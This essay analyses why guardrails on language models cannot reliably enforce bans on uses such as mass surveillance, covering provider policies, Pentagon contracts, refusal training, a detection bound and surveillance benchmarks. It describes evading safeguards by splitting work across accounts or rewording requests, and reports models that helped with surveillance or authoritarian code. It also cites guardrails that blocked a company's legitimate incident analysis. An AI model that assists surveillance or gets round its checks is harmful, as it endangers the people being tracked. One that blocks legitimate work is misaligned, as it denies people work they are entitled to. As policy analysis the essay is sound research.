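# Why technical guardrails on AI models cannot reliably enforce restrictions on uses such as surveillance

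## Guardrails and the difference between blocking outputs and restricting uses

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that produces text, code and analysis in response to written requests. Students, hospitals, police departments and armies may all use the same model, and the companies that sell access to it do not want it to do everything those customers might ask. They therefore publish a usage policy, which states what customers may do with the model, and build guardrails, which are technical measures in or around the model that stop unwanted use. Refusal training makes the model decline certain requests. Filters, also called classifiers, are separate models that read requests or answers and block or flag those that match a rule. Providers also monitor customers' use over time.

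Developers have put their heaviest guardrails around weapons and hacking. It became pressing in 2026 to know whether the same tools can prevent surveillance. *AI's mass surveillance problem* (Axios, 2026) describes how the US Department of Defense wanted to use AI for essentially any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI then signed its own military contract and stated in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its "safety stack", the guardrails it runs around a deployed model, would help it verify that nobody broke its rule against such surveillance.

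An agency might want to know who took part in a series of protests. It could collect public social media posts about the marches and buy phone location records from a data broker, a company that gathers and sells such data. A model could then extract names, dates and places from the posts, match them to phones that were on the route, and write a profile of each person that covers where they live, whom they marched with and what they have posted since. The agency could do all this without tapping a phone or breaking into an account. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns that pairing capable models with large government data holdings, including purchased data, could change the practical limits of surveillance even if the government obtained every dataset legally.

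### The path of a single request

Suppose an analyst at this agency pastes two hundred posts into a chat window and asks for a table of the accounts whose owners say they attended the march on June 14.

The usage policy applies before the analyst types anything. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to track people without their consent by monitoring their location, online activities or associations, and extends the ban to "analysis of previously collected data". As worded, the ban covers the analyst's project, though Anthropic reserves the right to agree different use restrictions with certain government customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid profiling or monitoring people's private information without their authorization, and require the company's approval for national security, law enforcement or intelligence work. A policy receives no data and does not block anything,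 but it gives the provider grounds to act if another stage reveals a violation.

The operator's instructions come next. The operator is whoever built the product on the model, in this case perhaps a software contractor. Its instructions reach the model before the analyst's message and can narrow what the model does or tell it what the product is for. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it gives each instruction a level of authority, so its own rules override the operator's, and the operator's override the user's.

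An input filter then receives the text of the request and can pass it on, flag it or block it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, describes one such system. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Only messages on those topics go to a slower model that judges how dangerous the content is. A table of people who attended a march concerns neither topic, so this monitor should let it through. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each looking for a specific type of harm. When one detects that harm, the company can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer.

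The refusal-trained model receives the operator's instructions, the analyst's message and the pasted posts. It can comply, comply in part or decline. This layer performs well in the fields where OpenAI has trained hardest. In its own biology tests, OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra's responses as safe for 99.8 percent of severe requests and 97 percent of dual-use requests, which can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes.

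An output filter checks the answer as the model produces it, and can withhold it. OpenAI also uses classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. If their pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a second check confirms the problem or clears the answer. Like the input filter, though, these checks cover only the conversation. They don't cover the agency's other databases or the meeting where someone decides what to do with the table.

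Logs record past exchanges, to the extent that the provider keeps them, and let the provider look across many requests. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries together to find behavior that looks like a violation only in aggregate. This is the first stage at which two hundred small tables could start to look like a surveillance program, and the analyst already has the tables by then.

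In the last stage, account review, automated systems and sometimes employees examine an account's history and can warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Safety checks*, describes the process introduced with GPT-5. An organization that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because some of the affected accounts belong to people doing legitimate defensive work.

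The usage policy only partly overlaps with what these stages check. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) found that providers had built no safeguards for some of the terms they imposed. Conversely, Anthropic tells users that encountering a block does not by itself mean they have violated the policy. A promise about surveillance may therefore be in the part of the policy that no filter covers.

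### Two kinds of rule

Output restrictions limit what a model may say or do in an exchange, while use restrictions limit what people may do with the model's outputs, for what purpose and to whom.

"Do not give synthesis steps for a nerve agent" is an output restriction. A chemist can tell whether an answer contains working steps without knowing who asked for it. "Do not use this model for mass surveillance" is a use restriction, and no expert could tell from the analyst's table alone whether it had been violated. A reporter reconstructing the march or a defense lawyer looking for witnesses might ask for an identical table. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who is acting, on whom, with what data and under what authority, and the text may not include any of that. Anthropic's surveillance clause depends throughout on facts outside the conversation, such as consent and purpose. The company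 permits journalism, aggregated analysis and tracking that people have agreed to, as long as the purpose is not a prohibited one.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that is not visible while developers are building the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a stronger conclusion in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is the phishing email, which may only tell the recipient about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model never receives. To avoid writing any phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails. They allowed for a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, where the content is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first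 included non-consensual intimate imagery, mistaking a restriction on use for a restriction on outputs, and removed it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person depicted has consented.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a published reply, disputes the essay's general claim. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. That seems right, and chemical and biological weapons are the best case for it. Even there, the boundary is less clear than the nerve-agent example suggests, because much of what a weapon-maker would ask is ordinary laboratory science. OpenAI therefore blocks more than the most dangerous requests. For instance, it restricts help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, but gives vetted life-science organizations wider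 access. The filter works by topic, so OpenAI checks the customer's identity as a substitute for judging their purpose.

That arrangement seems hard to apply to the protest example. Developers would have to block requests to read posts, match records and summarize information about people, which make up a large share of ordinary office work. Vetting would also help less. A biology access program is based on the assumption that an institution with good credentials is less likely to misuse the model, but a rule against government surveillance is meant to restrict a customer with impeccable credentials.

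Developers face a similar difficulty in keeping the capability out of the model to begin with. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) distinguishes guardrails that limit access to a capability from measures that keep harmful knowledge out of the model, such as removing documents from its training data. A developer can at least try this with weapons chemistry, but profiling protesters requires no special body of knowledge to remove.

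Developers that invest in guardrails can make a narrow restriction on outputs expensive to break. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an independent test of four leading models on chemical, biological, cyber and related threats. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's guardrails on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their tools would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one. The figure for Grok 4.5 was $58. FAR.AI stresses that the results are only a lower bound on how vulnerable the models are, and more expert attackers have done better against one of the two strong models. The test did not cover surveillance, where it is not obvious what a harmful request would look like.

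### What counts as reliable enforcement

No guardrail stops everything, and it would be unfair to require one to. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make finding them slow and costly. It is reasonable to call enforcement reliable if a guardrail catches a high share of a determined customer's prohibited requests, blocks few enough permitted ones that the product stays usable, and has no easy workaround.

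The first two parts of that standard are measurable. The catch rate is the share of prohibited requests that a guardrail blocks or flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of permitted requests that it wrongly blocks or flags. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-6 Astra with its guardrails on, and OpenAI published the results. The system refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and 4.7 percent of the benign ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had both a lower catch rate, 66.2 percent, and a lower false-flag rate, 1 percent. How many false flags a provider can tolerate depends partly on how rare prohibited requests are.

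To compute either rate, someone must first label each test request as prohibited or permitted. Biologists can do this for questions about pathogens, but it is unclear how to label the request for the analyst's table, because the same request can serve a prohibited use or a permitted one.

A casual user may give up after a refusal, but a determined one, such as an agency with a budget and a deadline, can reword the request, divide the work among several analysts or have a contractor write code that does the matching without a model. OpenAI's list of the cyber threats it plans for includes a version of this problem, in which someone spreads an attack over several sessions, accounts or tools so that each step would be allowed on its own.

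Users can get around a guardrail within the provider's own service, for example by opening a second account or splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces. They can also switch to a competitor's model or to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. A provider that has promised only that its own model will not be used for mass surveillance can keep that promise while the agency builds the profiles with someone else's model, a change that would make little difference to the people who marched on June 14.

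## What counts as prohibited surveillance

An engineer who builds a filter against surveillance needs a rule for which requests to block. The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all contain one, and so do the contracts under which the US military uses OpenAI's and Google's models. The rules differ enough that the protest project could break one of them and comply with another.

### The usage policies

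Anthropic's policy is the most detailed. It bans tracking people without their consent, lists facial recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in law enforcement investigations as examples of prohibited surveillance, and forbids customers to build or improve tools for it. A contractor who used Claude to write the code that matches names to phones would break that rule even without seeing a marcher's data. Other clauses depend on motive, such as the ban on compiling a dossier on someone to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". The current text took effect on November 12, and Anthropic explained in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it had based the changes partly on new patterns of surveillance misuse from the past year.

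The written exception for governments is narrow. According to Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, the company may let selected agencies use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, but the ban on domestic surveillance still applies. When choosing agencies, Anthropic considers their legal authorities and how much independent and democratic oversight they face.

OpenAI's policy depends more on the type of information. It bans unauthorized monitoring of "private or sensitive information", and posts that marchers published under their own names are not clearly private or sensitive. The policy separately bans classifying individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, expressly including profiling, and that ban would probably cover the finished profiles.

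OpenAI can exempt government partners from some of these rules case by case, but not from its ban on mass domestic surveillance. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published in July 2026, describes such surveillance as including "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". The ban also covers retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights, so it would prohibit the protest project if the agency meant to punish the marchers. The same project might be allowed if officials had approved it to look for a violent group in the crowd.

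Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers surveillance in seven words, forbidding content that "Tracks or monitors people without their consent". Google may make exceptions where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", and a security agency would probably say that most of its work meets that test. Google's Pentagon contract, as quoted by The Next Web in April 2026, states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". If the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as to weapons, an agency might comply by having an officer review the profiles the system produces.

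### OpenAI's February wording

OpenAI published excerpts from its Pentagon contract on February 28, 2026. The excerpts let the military use the system "for all lawful purposes" but set limits on intelligence work. Any handling of private information must comply with several surveillance laws, military directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose, and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The excerpts also prohibit "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

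Suppose the agency in the protest example belongs to the Department of Defense. It would need a foreign intelligence purpose, which is a real obstacle because the march was a domestic event. The agency might still get past this requirement by stating that it is looking for foreign funding of the organizers.

The word "unconstrained" would be less of an obstacle for the agency. The project is already limited to a single march, and the agency could require a supervisor to approve every profile. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that any constraint would arguably take monitoring outside the clause. OpenAI reads the clause more strictly. A spokesperson told The Verge that nobody could use the system to collect or analyze Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, replied that this statement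 was also full of modifying words and was not a complete prohibition. Matching every phone on the route probably counts as "bulk", but it is harder to say whether forty separate profiles of forty organizers would.

The term "private information" is no easier to apply. It may not cover the posts, because they are public. The phone records show where each marcher sleeps, which most people would call private, but a broker will sell them. Combining the two in a profile could reveal more than either alone, and the excerpts leave unclear whether combining public facts can produce private information.

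The phrase "as consistent with these authorities" can be read in two ways. The ban might forbid some things that the law permits, or it might forbid only what the law already forbids. In the second case, the clause adds nothing to a contract that already limits the military to lawful purposes. OpenAI relied on the law in its own explanation, writing that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract makes this explicit.

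Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the policies OpenAI cites could change, and that nothing the company had released would prevent that. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the standard. The excerpts support this better for weapons than for surveillance, because they cite the directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, but give no version or date for the military directives on intelligence.

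### Data that agencies buy

Whether existing law forbids the protest project depends largely on the phone records. These are commercially acquired data, meaning personal data that an agency buys from companies. Brokers get many of them from phone apps that log where their users go.

Two agencies in the US Department of Defense have acknowledged buying such data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data, and the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed in 2024 that it bought web browsing records. Transformer cites both cases, along with a 2020 statement by Senator Ron Wyden that the broker X-Mode was selling data from phones in the United States to military customers through defense contractors.

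In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain a person's location history from their phone company. An internal Defense Intelligence Agency memo, quoted in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, took the position that this ruling does not require the agency to get a warrant before buying or using commercially available data for intelligence. On this view, the government needs a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over a customer's movements, but not to buy similar information from a broker. The agency in the protest example could therefore buy the marchers' locations without a judge's approval.

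Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon reportedly broke down over unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. According to the New York Times account that Transformer quotes, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of this data. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use it on the commercial data. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the talks soon afterwards. Michael later wrote that Anthropic had tried to stop the department from using any "PUBLIC" database, and that this would have hurt military readiness. He and Anthropic may have been describing many of the same records.

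OpenAI's staff at first denied that the issue arose. Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, said the Pentagon had not asked for analysis of bulk data bought from brokers and that the agreement did not permit it. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. The agencies' own statements contradict her. Mulligan later conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying datasets, but maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. That distinction is reasonable, because a model provider can refuse to analyze data it cannot keep off the market. But at that point neither Barak nor Mulligan could identify a clause that prohibited such analysis.

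### The March additions

OpenAI announced new language on March 2. One sentence says that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The next says the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through commercially acquired personal or identifiable information. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement.

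This was a substantial improvement. The agency in the example deliberately used purchased phone records to learn who had marched, which is close to what the second sentence describes. If the department's intelligence agencies are also excluded, the two agencies best known for buying such data cannot use the system at all. OpenAI can also point out that the sentence records the department's understanding, which supports Barak's claim that both sides interpret the deal the same way.

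Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", and on a practice called incidental collection. An agency that gathers data on a foreign target also gathers data on the people around that target, some of whom are Americans. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* explains that "incidental" here means secondary rather than accidental. The agency may know that it will collect Americans' data, and the government has long asserted a legal right to do so. The article cites a 2013 Senate hearing at which Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "Not wittingly". Months later, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the NSA routinely collected such data.

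Suppose the agency suspects that two foreign operatives joined the march. It buys the records of every phone on the route and has the model identify which belonged to the operatives and who walked near them. The stated targets are two foreigners, but the model has processed the movements of thousands of Americans. An analyst might later look up an organizer in the results. That search would be deliberate, yet the agency could say it had acquired the organizer's data incidentally while pursuing someone else. Tech Policy Press and EFF, a digital rights group, raised similar concerns about the two words. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the caveat about intent was a "get out of jail free card".

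Some qualifier of this kind is probably unavoidable. Without one, the military would breach the contract whenever an American's name turned up in a foreign document. But the same word also exempts a dataset covering a whole city.

Brad Carson, a former under secretary and general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon probably would not apply the word "surveillance" to what people fear most: using a language model to build dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the published excerpts do not define "tracking", "surveillance" or "monitoring". The agency could argue that the broker did the tracking months earlier and that the model only summarized old records. Anthropic's policy addresses this argument by including the analysis of previously collected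 data. OpenAI's July principles also list "analysis", but its March contract language does not.

"Consistent with applicable laws" raises the same question as the similar phrase in the February wording. Officials have generally maintained that their surveillance programs were legal, including the ones Snowden exposed, so an agency that considers its purchases lawful may conclude that the clause doesn't prohibit them.

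Outsiders cannot settle these questions from excerpts. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that any analysis is incomplete without the full text and details of the type of agreement involved. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clarify matters. He saw two unwelcome possibilities. OpenAI might know its restrictions are empty, or it might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. The second would be harder to detect, because both sides could sincerely say they were honoring the agreement.

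### Who the rules protect

The February and March clauses protect "U.S. persons", and the March one adds "nationals". In American surveillance law, US persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents. Neither clause would protect a foreign student who marched on June 14 beside an American classmate, although the agency could profile both students in the same way.

People abroad have even less protection. Irion (2026) notes in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 authorize the interception of foreigners' communications overseas, and that Anthropic's objection, too, covered only surveillance within the United States. These programs also incidentally collect data about Americans, so a rule that lets a model analyze foreign communications freely will expose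 some Americans as well.

OpenAI's July principles are broader than its contract clauses. They define domestic surveillance as a government's surveillance of its own population "or other people within its jurisdiction", which includes the foreign student. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) states that the principles apply to the company's existing military work and that the contract's restrictions are consistent with them. A filter that followed the principles would protect the student, while one that followed the March wording would first have to establish who was American. A location record typically contains a device identifier, a time and coordinates, which don't reveal a person's citizenship.

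### Encoding one reading

Irion expects contractual safeguards to fail and argues that only brakes "hardwired into the AI model" would be a reliable deterrent. Engineers would still need to know which requests to block. To train a classifier, they need labelled example requests, and whoever labels them has to interpret the restriction by deciding, for example, whether forty profiles are "bulk", whether purchased locations are "private" and whether a search for two foreigners in a crowd of Americans is "domestic surveillance".

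The choice of definition can matter more than the quality of the classifier. Suppose the agency sends 1,000 requests, 100 of which involve profiling Americans with purchased data. OpenAI considers all 100 prohibited, but the agency considers only 10 prohibited and the other 90 lawful analysis. A filter that blocks exactly those 10 works perfectly by the agency's standard but catches only 10 percent of what OpenAI prohibits. Blocking all 100 would meet OpenAI's standard perfectly, but the agency would lose 90 of its 990 permitted requests, a false-flag rate of about 9 percent. That is nearly double the rate SecureBio measured for GPT-6 Astra on benign biology questions.

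More training data would not reduce either error, because each filter already does what its designers intended. The company and the agency would have to agree on the 90 disputed requests. If they could not, the outcome would depend on which of them had the authority to change the filter.

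## What a safety-trained model can tell about purpose

Even if OpenAI and the agency settled all 90 disputed requests, the model would still have to recognize prohibited requests, which developers teach it to do through refusal training. This training can work well when a request's wording reveals its purpose, but it cannot teach the model to distinguish a permitted request from a prohibited one with the same wording. Surveillance work produces many such pairs.

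### How refusal training works

A newly built language model continues whatever text it receives, including a request for help with a crime. Developers usually combine several methods to change this.

The most direct method is to train on examples. Employees or contractors write requests and good answers to them, some of which are refusals. The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer trains a separate model to score answers by predicting these choices, then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. Developers can also score answers by rule, for instance by checking whether an answer declined a request on a listed topic. In Constitutional AI, a method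 from Anthropic, the developer writes principles, has the model criticize and revise its own answers against them, and uses a model rather than a person to choose between answers.

Each method relies on a person or model to judge whether refusal was the right response to a given text. Suppose the training data contains ten copies of the request for a table of marchers, and the labelers somehow know that nine came from reporters and lawyers and one from the agency. They mark only the agency's copy for refusal. Because the copies are identical, the model cannot learn to refuse that one and answer the other nine. At best, it can match the labels on average by refusing about one time in ten, no matter who asks.

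After training, the model calculates each word of its answer from its fixed weights and the text it is given, which includes the operator's instructions, the conversation and any files or search results. The weights hold general knowledge, for example that governments have spied on protest movements, but that knowledge is the same whether a reporter or an intelligence officer is asking.

### The tax auditor

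Boaz Barak, the OpenAI safety researcher who defended the Pentagon contract, gave an example of this problem in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post on the blog Windows on Theory. In his example, the US tax agency, the IRS, has replaced its workforce with AI agents, and its leaders order investigations of their political enemies, assigning each agent one person to audit. Barak writes that even if every agent were individually well aligned, it might have no way to know that someone had picked its target for political reasons. A human auditor goes home, reads the news and can work out the broader context, but an agent knows only what it learns from the order and the audit.

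The audit itself may be proper, since the law allows the IRS to examine tax returns and this one may contain real errors. The abuse is the choice of target, which someone made before the agent received the file.

A search engine would help the agent only a little. The agent might discover that the taxpayer is a well-known critic of the government, but some critics do underpay their taxes, and an agent that refused every such case would make politicians and activists immune to audits. Better evidence would come from comparing everyone the agency chose to audit with everyone it didn't, but no single case file contains that comparison.

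The protest project has the same structure, because the decision that turns the analyst's table into surveillance was made in a meeting the model has no record of.

### A limit on any guardrail that reads only the exchange

This limit has a precise form. Call everything that a guardrail can read an exchange: the instructions, the messages, the files and the model's answers. Let P(x) be the share of permitted exchanges that have content x, and let Q(x) be the share of prohibited exchanges that have it. The total variation distance between the two is half the sum of the absolute differences over all possible exchanges:

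TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

The distance is 0 if permitted and prohibited exchanges look exactly alike, and 1 if no exchange could belong to both groups.

Now take any guardrail and let B be the set of exchanges it blocks. Its catch rate is the total of Q(x) over B, and its false-flag rate is the total of P(x) over B. Subtracting one from the other gives:

catch rate − false-flag rate = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)], summed over the exchanges in B

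Some of these terms are positive and others negative. The sum is largest when B contains every exchange for which Q(x) is greater than P(x) and no others. Because P and Q each add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel out across all exchanges, so the positive ones make up exactly half of the total absolute difference. That half is the total variation distance. Therefore:

catch rate − false-flag rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

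A guardrail that blocks some exchanges at random only averages over different choices of B, so it cannot do better.

The following table works through a case with invented figures, in which an agency's analysts send three kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Share of permitted requests | Share of prohibited requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an aim of monitoring people | 1% | 10% | +9 points |
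| Matches names to location records, states no aim | 9% | 30% | +21 points |
| Extracts or summarizes posts, states no aim | 90% | 60% | −30 points |

The distance is half of 9 + 21 + 30, or 30 percentage points. A guardrail that blocks only the requests with a stated aim catches 10 percent of prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of permitted ones. If it also blocks requests for location matching, it catches 40 percent and wrongly blocks 10 percent. The gap between those two rates is then 30 points, the maximum possible.

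According to the bound, a provider that wanted to catch 90 percent of surveillance requests would have to accept a false-flag rate of at least 60 percent. The actual rate would be 85 percent, because the guardrail would also have to block five sixths of the ordinary extraction and summary requests. A more capable model could not improve on this, because the requests it would need to separate are the same.

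The bound is also loose for guardrails with few false flags. At a 1 percent false-flag rate, it allows for catching up to 31 percent of prohibited requests, but the best possible result in this example is 10 percent. The same issue arises in privacy research, where the bound limits how well an attacker can tell whether a model's training data included a particular record. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) cautions that the distance alone reveals little about tests with very low false-positive rates, and derives a tighter limit for them. That limit is more relevant to commercial providers, who usually want to keep false flags low.

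The 30-point gap in the table exists only because some analysts reveal what they are doing. If the agency's staff wrote prohibited requests the same way as permitted ones, the gap would fall to zero, and a guardrail that blocked 40 percent of prohibited requests would also block 40 percent of permitted ones.

Filters face the same limit as refusal-trained models, even if they read the model's answer or its internal activations. The model computes both from the exchange, so they cannot contain facts about the customer that the exchange lacked. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a study of AI agents that jointly probe a computer system while each looks harmless, states an equivalent limit for detectors. If half the cases are hostile, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance. That is 65 percent for the figures in the table and 50 percent when the distance is zero.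 The study lists four options for a defender: find an observable difference, add context such as stronger authorization, reveal less to everyone, or accept that some attacks will succeed.

None of this shows that the distance is small for real surveillance requests. Calculating it would require labeled requests of both kinds, which are as hard to get here as for measuring catch rates. Many people who want something prohibited may say so, and a model could then refuse them without inconveniencing anyone else.

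### Plain requests for help with surveillance

Several studies have tested whether models refuse when people ask openly. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) submitted 55 plain requests to ChatGPT through its public website in May 2026, each in a fresh session without logging in. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them, or 60 percent. It did so for 73 percent of a separate set of 55 requests that used jailbreaks.

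ChatGPT helped with all four plain requests for systems that combined several kinds of surveillance, and with six of seven about physical infrastructure such as camera networks. It helped with 17 of 26 requests to profile or locate individuals, infer private traits or write surveillance code. It helped least often with disinformation and censorship (four of 11) and with automated systems that monitor people with little human review (two of seven). Disinformation isn't surveillance in the ordinary sense, and without that category ChatGPT helped with 29 of 44 requests, or 66 percent.

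One person read every answer and recorded whether it gave substantive help, mentioned a legal or ethical concern, suggested a lawful alternative, or refused while still supplying something harmful such as code. Answers that declined the main request and offered only general information did not count as help. To check these labels, Hussain and Vincent had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 classify the answers to all 110 requests under two sets of instructions. Their labels matched the human reader's 84.5 to 95.5 percent of the time. Where the labels differed, the models had usually counted an answer as help when the reader had not, so the high rate of help is probably not due to the reader counting answers as help too readily.

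The study has other limits. It covers one product, and OpenAI does not disclose which model version the website was using. The researchers ran each plain request only once without a jailbreak. They coded responses as yes or no, so an overview just specific enough to count weighs as much as working code. Most importantly, they developed their requests by trial and error against ChatGPT, and they note that the resulting rates describe this set of requests, not ChatGPT's behavior in general.

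The 33 answers also combine two kinds of failure. Some requests were close to ordinary engineering, such as designing a large facial recognition system, which an airport might legitimately want. The text of such a request may give no reason to refuse. Others described the surveillance as covert or aimed it at political opponents, and ChatGPT often treated these as routine technical questions too. In one case it declined to help identify or suppress dissidents, then explained in the same answer how a government would find a protest's organizers. Better training could fix that answer, but it would not enable ChatGPT to determine whether a camera network was for an airport or a secret police force.

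An earlier benchmark, *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025), contains 585 requests about political and social harms, 98 of them on surveillance, and leaves out any that could plausibly be benign. According to an automated classifier, Claude Sonnet 4 complied with 6 percent of the surveillance requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 10 percent and GPT-4o with 16 percent. Five small open-weight models complied with 22 to 36 percent. All eight models are now old, but their results suggest that refusal training was already fairly effective against openly abusive requests, at least in the leading commercial models.

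Hussain and Vincent ran the same classifier on their own plain requests, and it counted 57 percent as successes. The two studies used different models, which may account for some of the difference, but the choice of requests probably explains much of it. Pandey and colleagues left out ambiguous requests because they needed to know which answers were wrong, but most of an agency's requests would be ambiguous in the same way.

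Developers also run their own surveillance tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions a set of multi-turn conversations about tracking and surveillance, which the company had updated to keep up with new threats. It also reports that the model handled requests related to the usage policy about as well as its predecessors. Presumably the surveillance conversations, too, contain enough information for Anthropic to decide which responses are failures.

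### Requests embedded in code

A model may also find evidence of purpose in the material it is working on. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* compared direct requests for help with authoritarian projects to requests that reached the model in other forms. In March 2026, Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios at six levels of difficulty. The scenarios included mass surveillance, disinformation and the use of customer data to find a company's critics. Other models scored each answer from one to five, and four or higher counted as resistance.

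Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 about half and DeepSeek V3.2 only about a fifth. All five complied somewhat more often when the wording was euphemistic. At the hardest level, each model received a routine programming task in a codebase evidently built for an authoritarian purpose, and all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 refused to build a facial recognition system to identify protest organizers, but it fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes raised a concern while doing the work, and once refused to improve code for targeting dissidents.

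Hall had made the purpose of the code obvious, so the distance bound does not explain this result. The models had the evidence and did not act on it. One likely reason is that refusal training relies heavily on conversations in which the request itself is harmful. In these tests, the request was harmless and the harm was in the surrounding files.

Developers have since made progress on this. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Anthropic had begun training and evaluating Claude on the test and that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved. By July 2026, the public leaderboard covered 20 models, nine levels and 103 scenarios kept out of training. Claude Fable 5 resisted 91 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 85 percent, compared with 53 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to the leaderboard scores reproduced in Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*.

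The gap between models was widest when the harm was not in the request itself. When it emerged over a series of coding tasks, Fable 5 resisted 22 of 24 times, while the Chinese model GLM 5.2 resisted 1 of 21 times. When the harmful content was in a data file, Fable 5 resisted all 21 times and Opus 4.8 resisted 12 of 24 times. These figures are not directly comparable with the March results because the levels had changed. But they show that some recent models can act on a purpose written into the material around a request, which none of the five models did reliably in March.

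These scores are all catch rates. The test has no matching set of legitimate requests, so it doesn't measure how often models wrongly flag them. Live in the Future wrongly interprets Fable 5's score as a refusal of 91 percent of all requests, when every request in the test was harmful. The same article describes a real case of false flags. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to use commercial models to analyze the attacker's commands. The providers' guardrails blocked the analysis because, in the company's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines instead. An attack and an investigation of it contain the same commands, just as the agency and the reporter might send the same request for a table of marchers.

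### How models respond to new context

A model may keep choosing an action after a new fact makes it harmful, even when the model can predict the harm. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) gave 12 models 351 dilemmas, each in two versions. The second version added a fact that made the previously safe action harmful. When a model had answered the first version correctly, it stuck with the old action in the second 32.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 15.1 percent in tests of everyday common sense. Choi and Kwon then asked three of the models to predict the consequences. These models correctly predicted the harm in 271 of the 320 cases where they had stuck with the harmful action.

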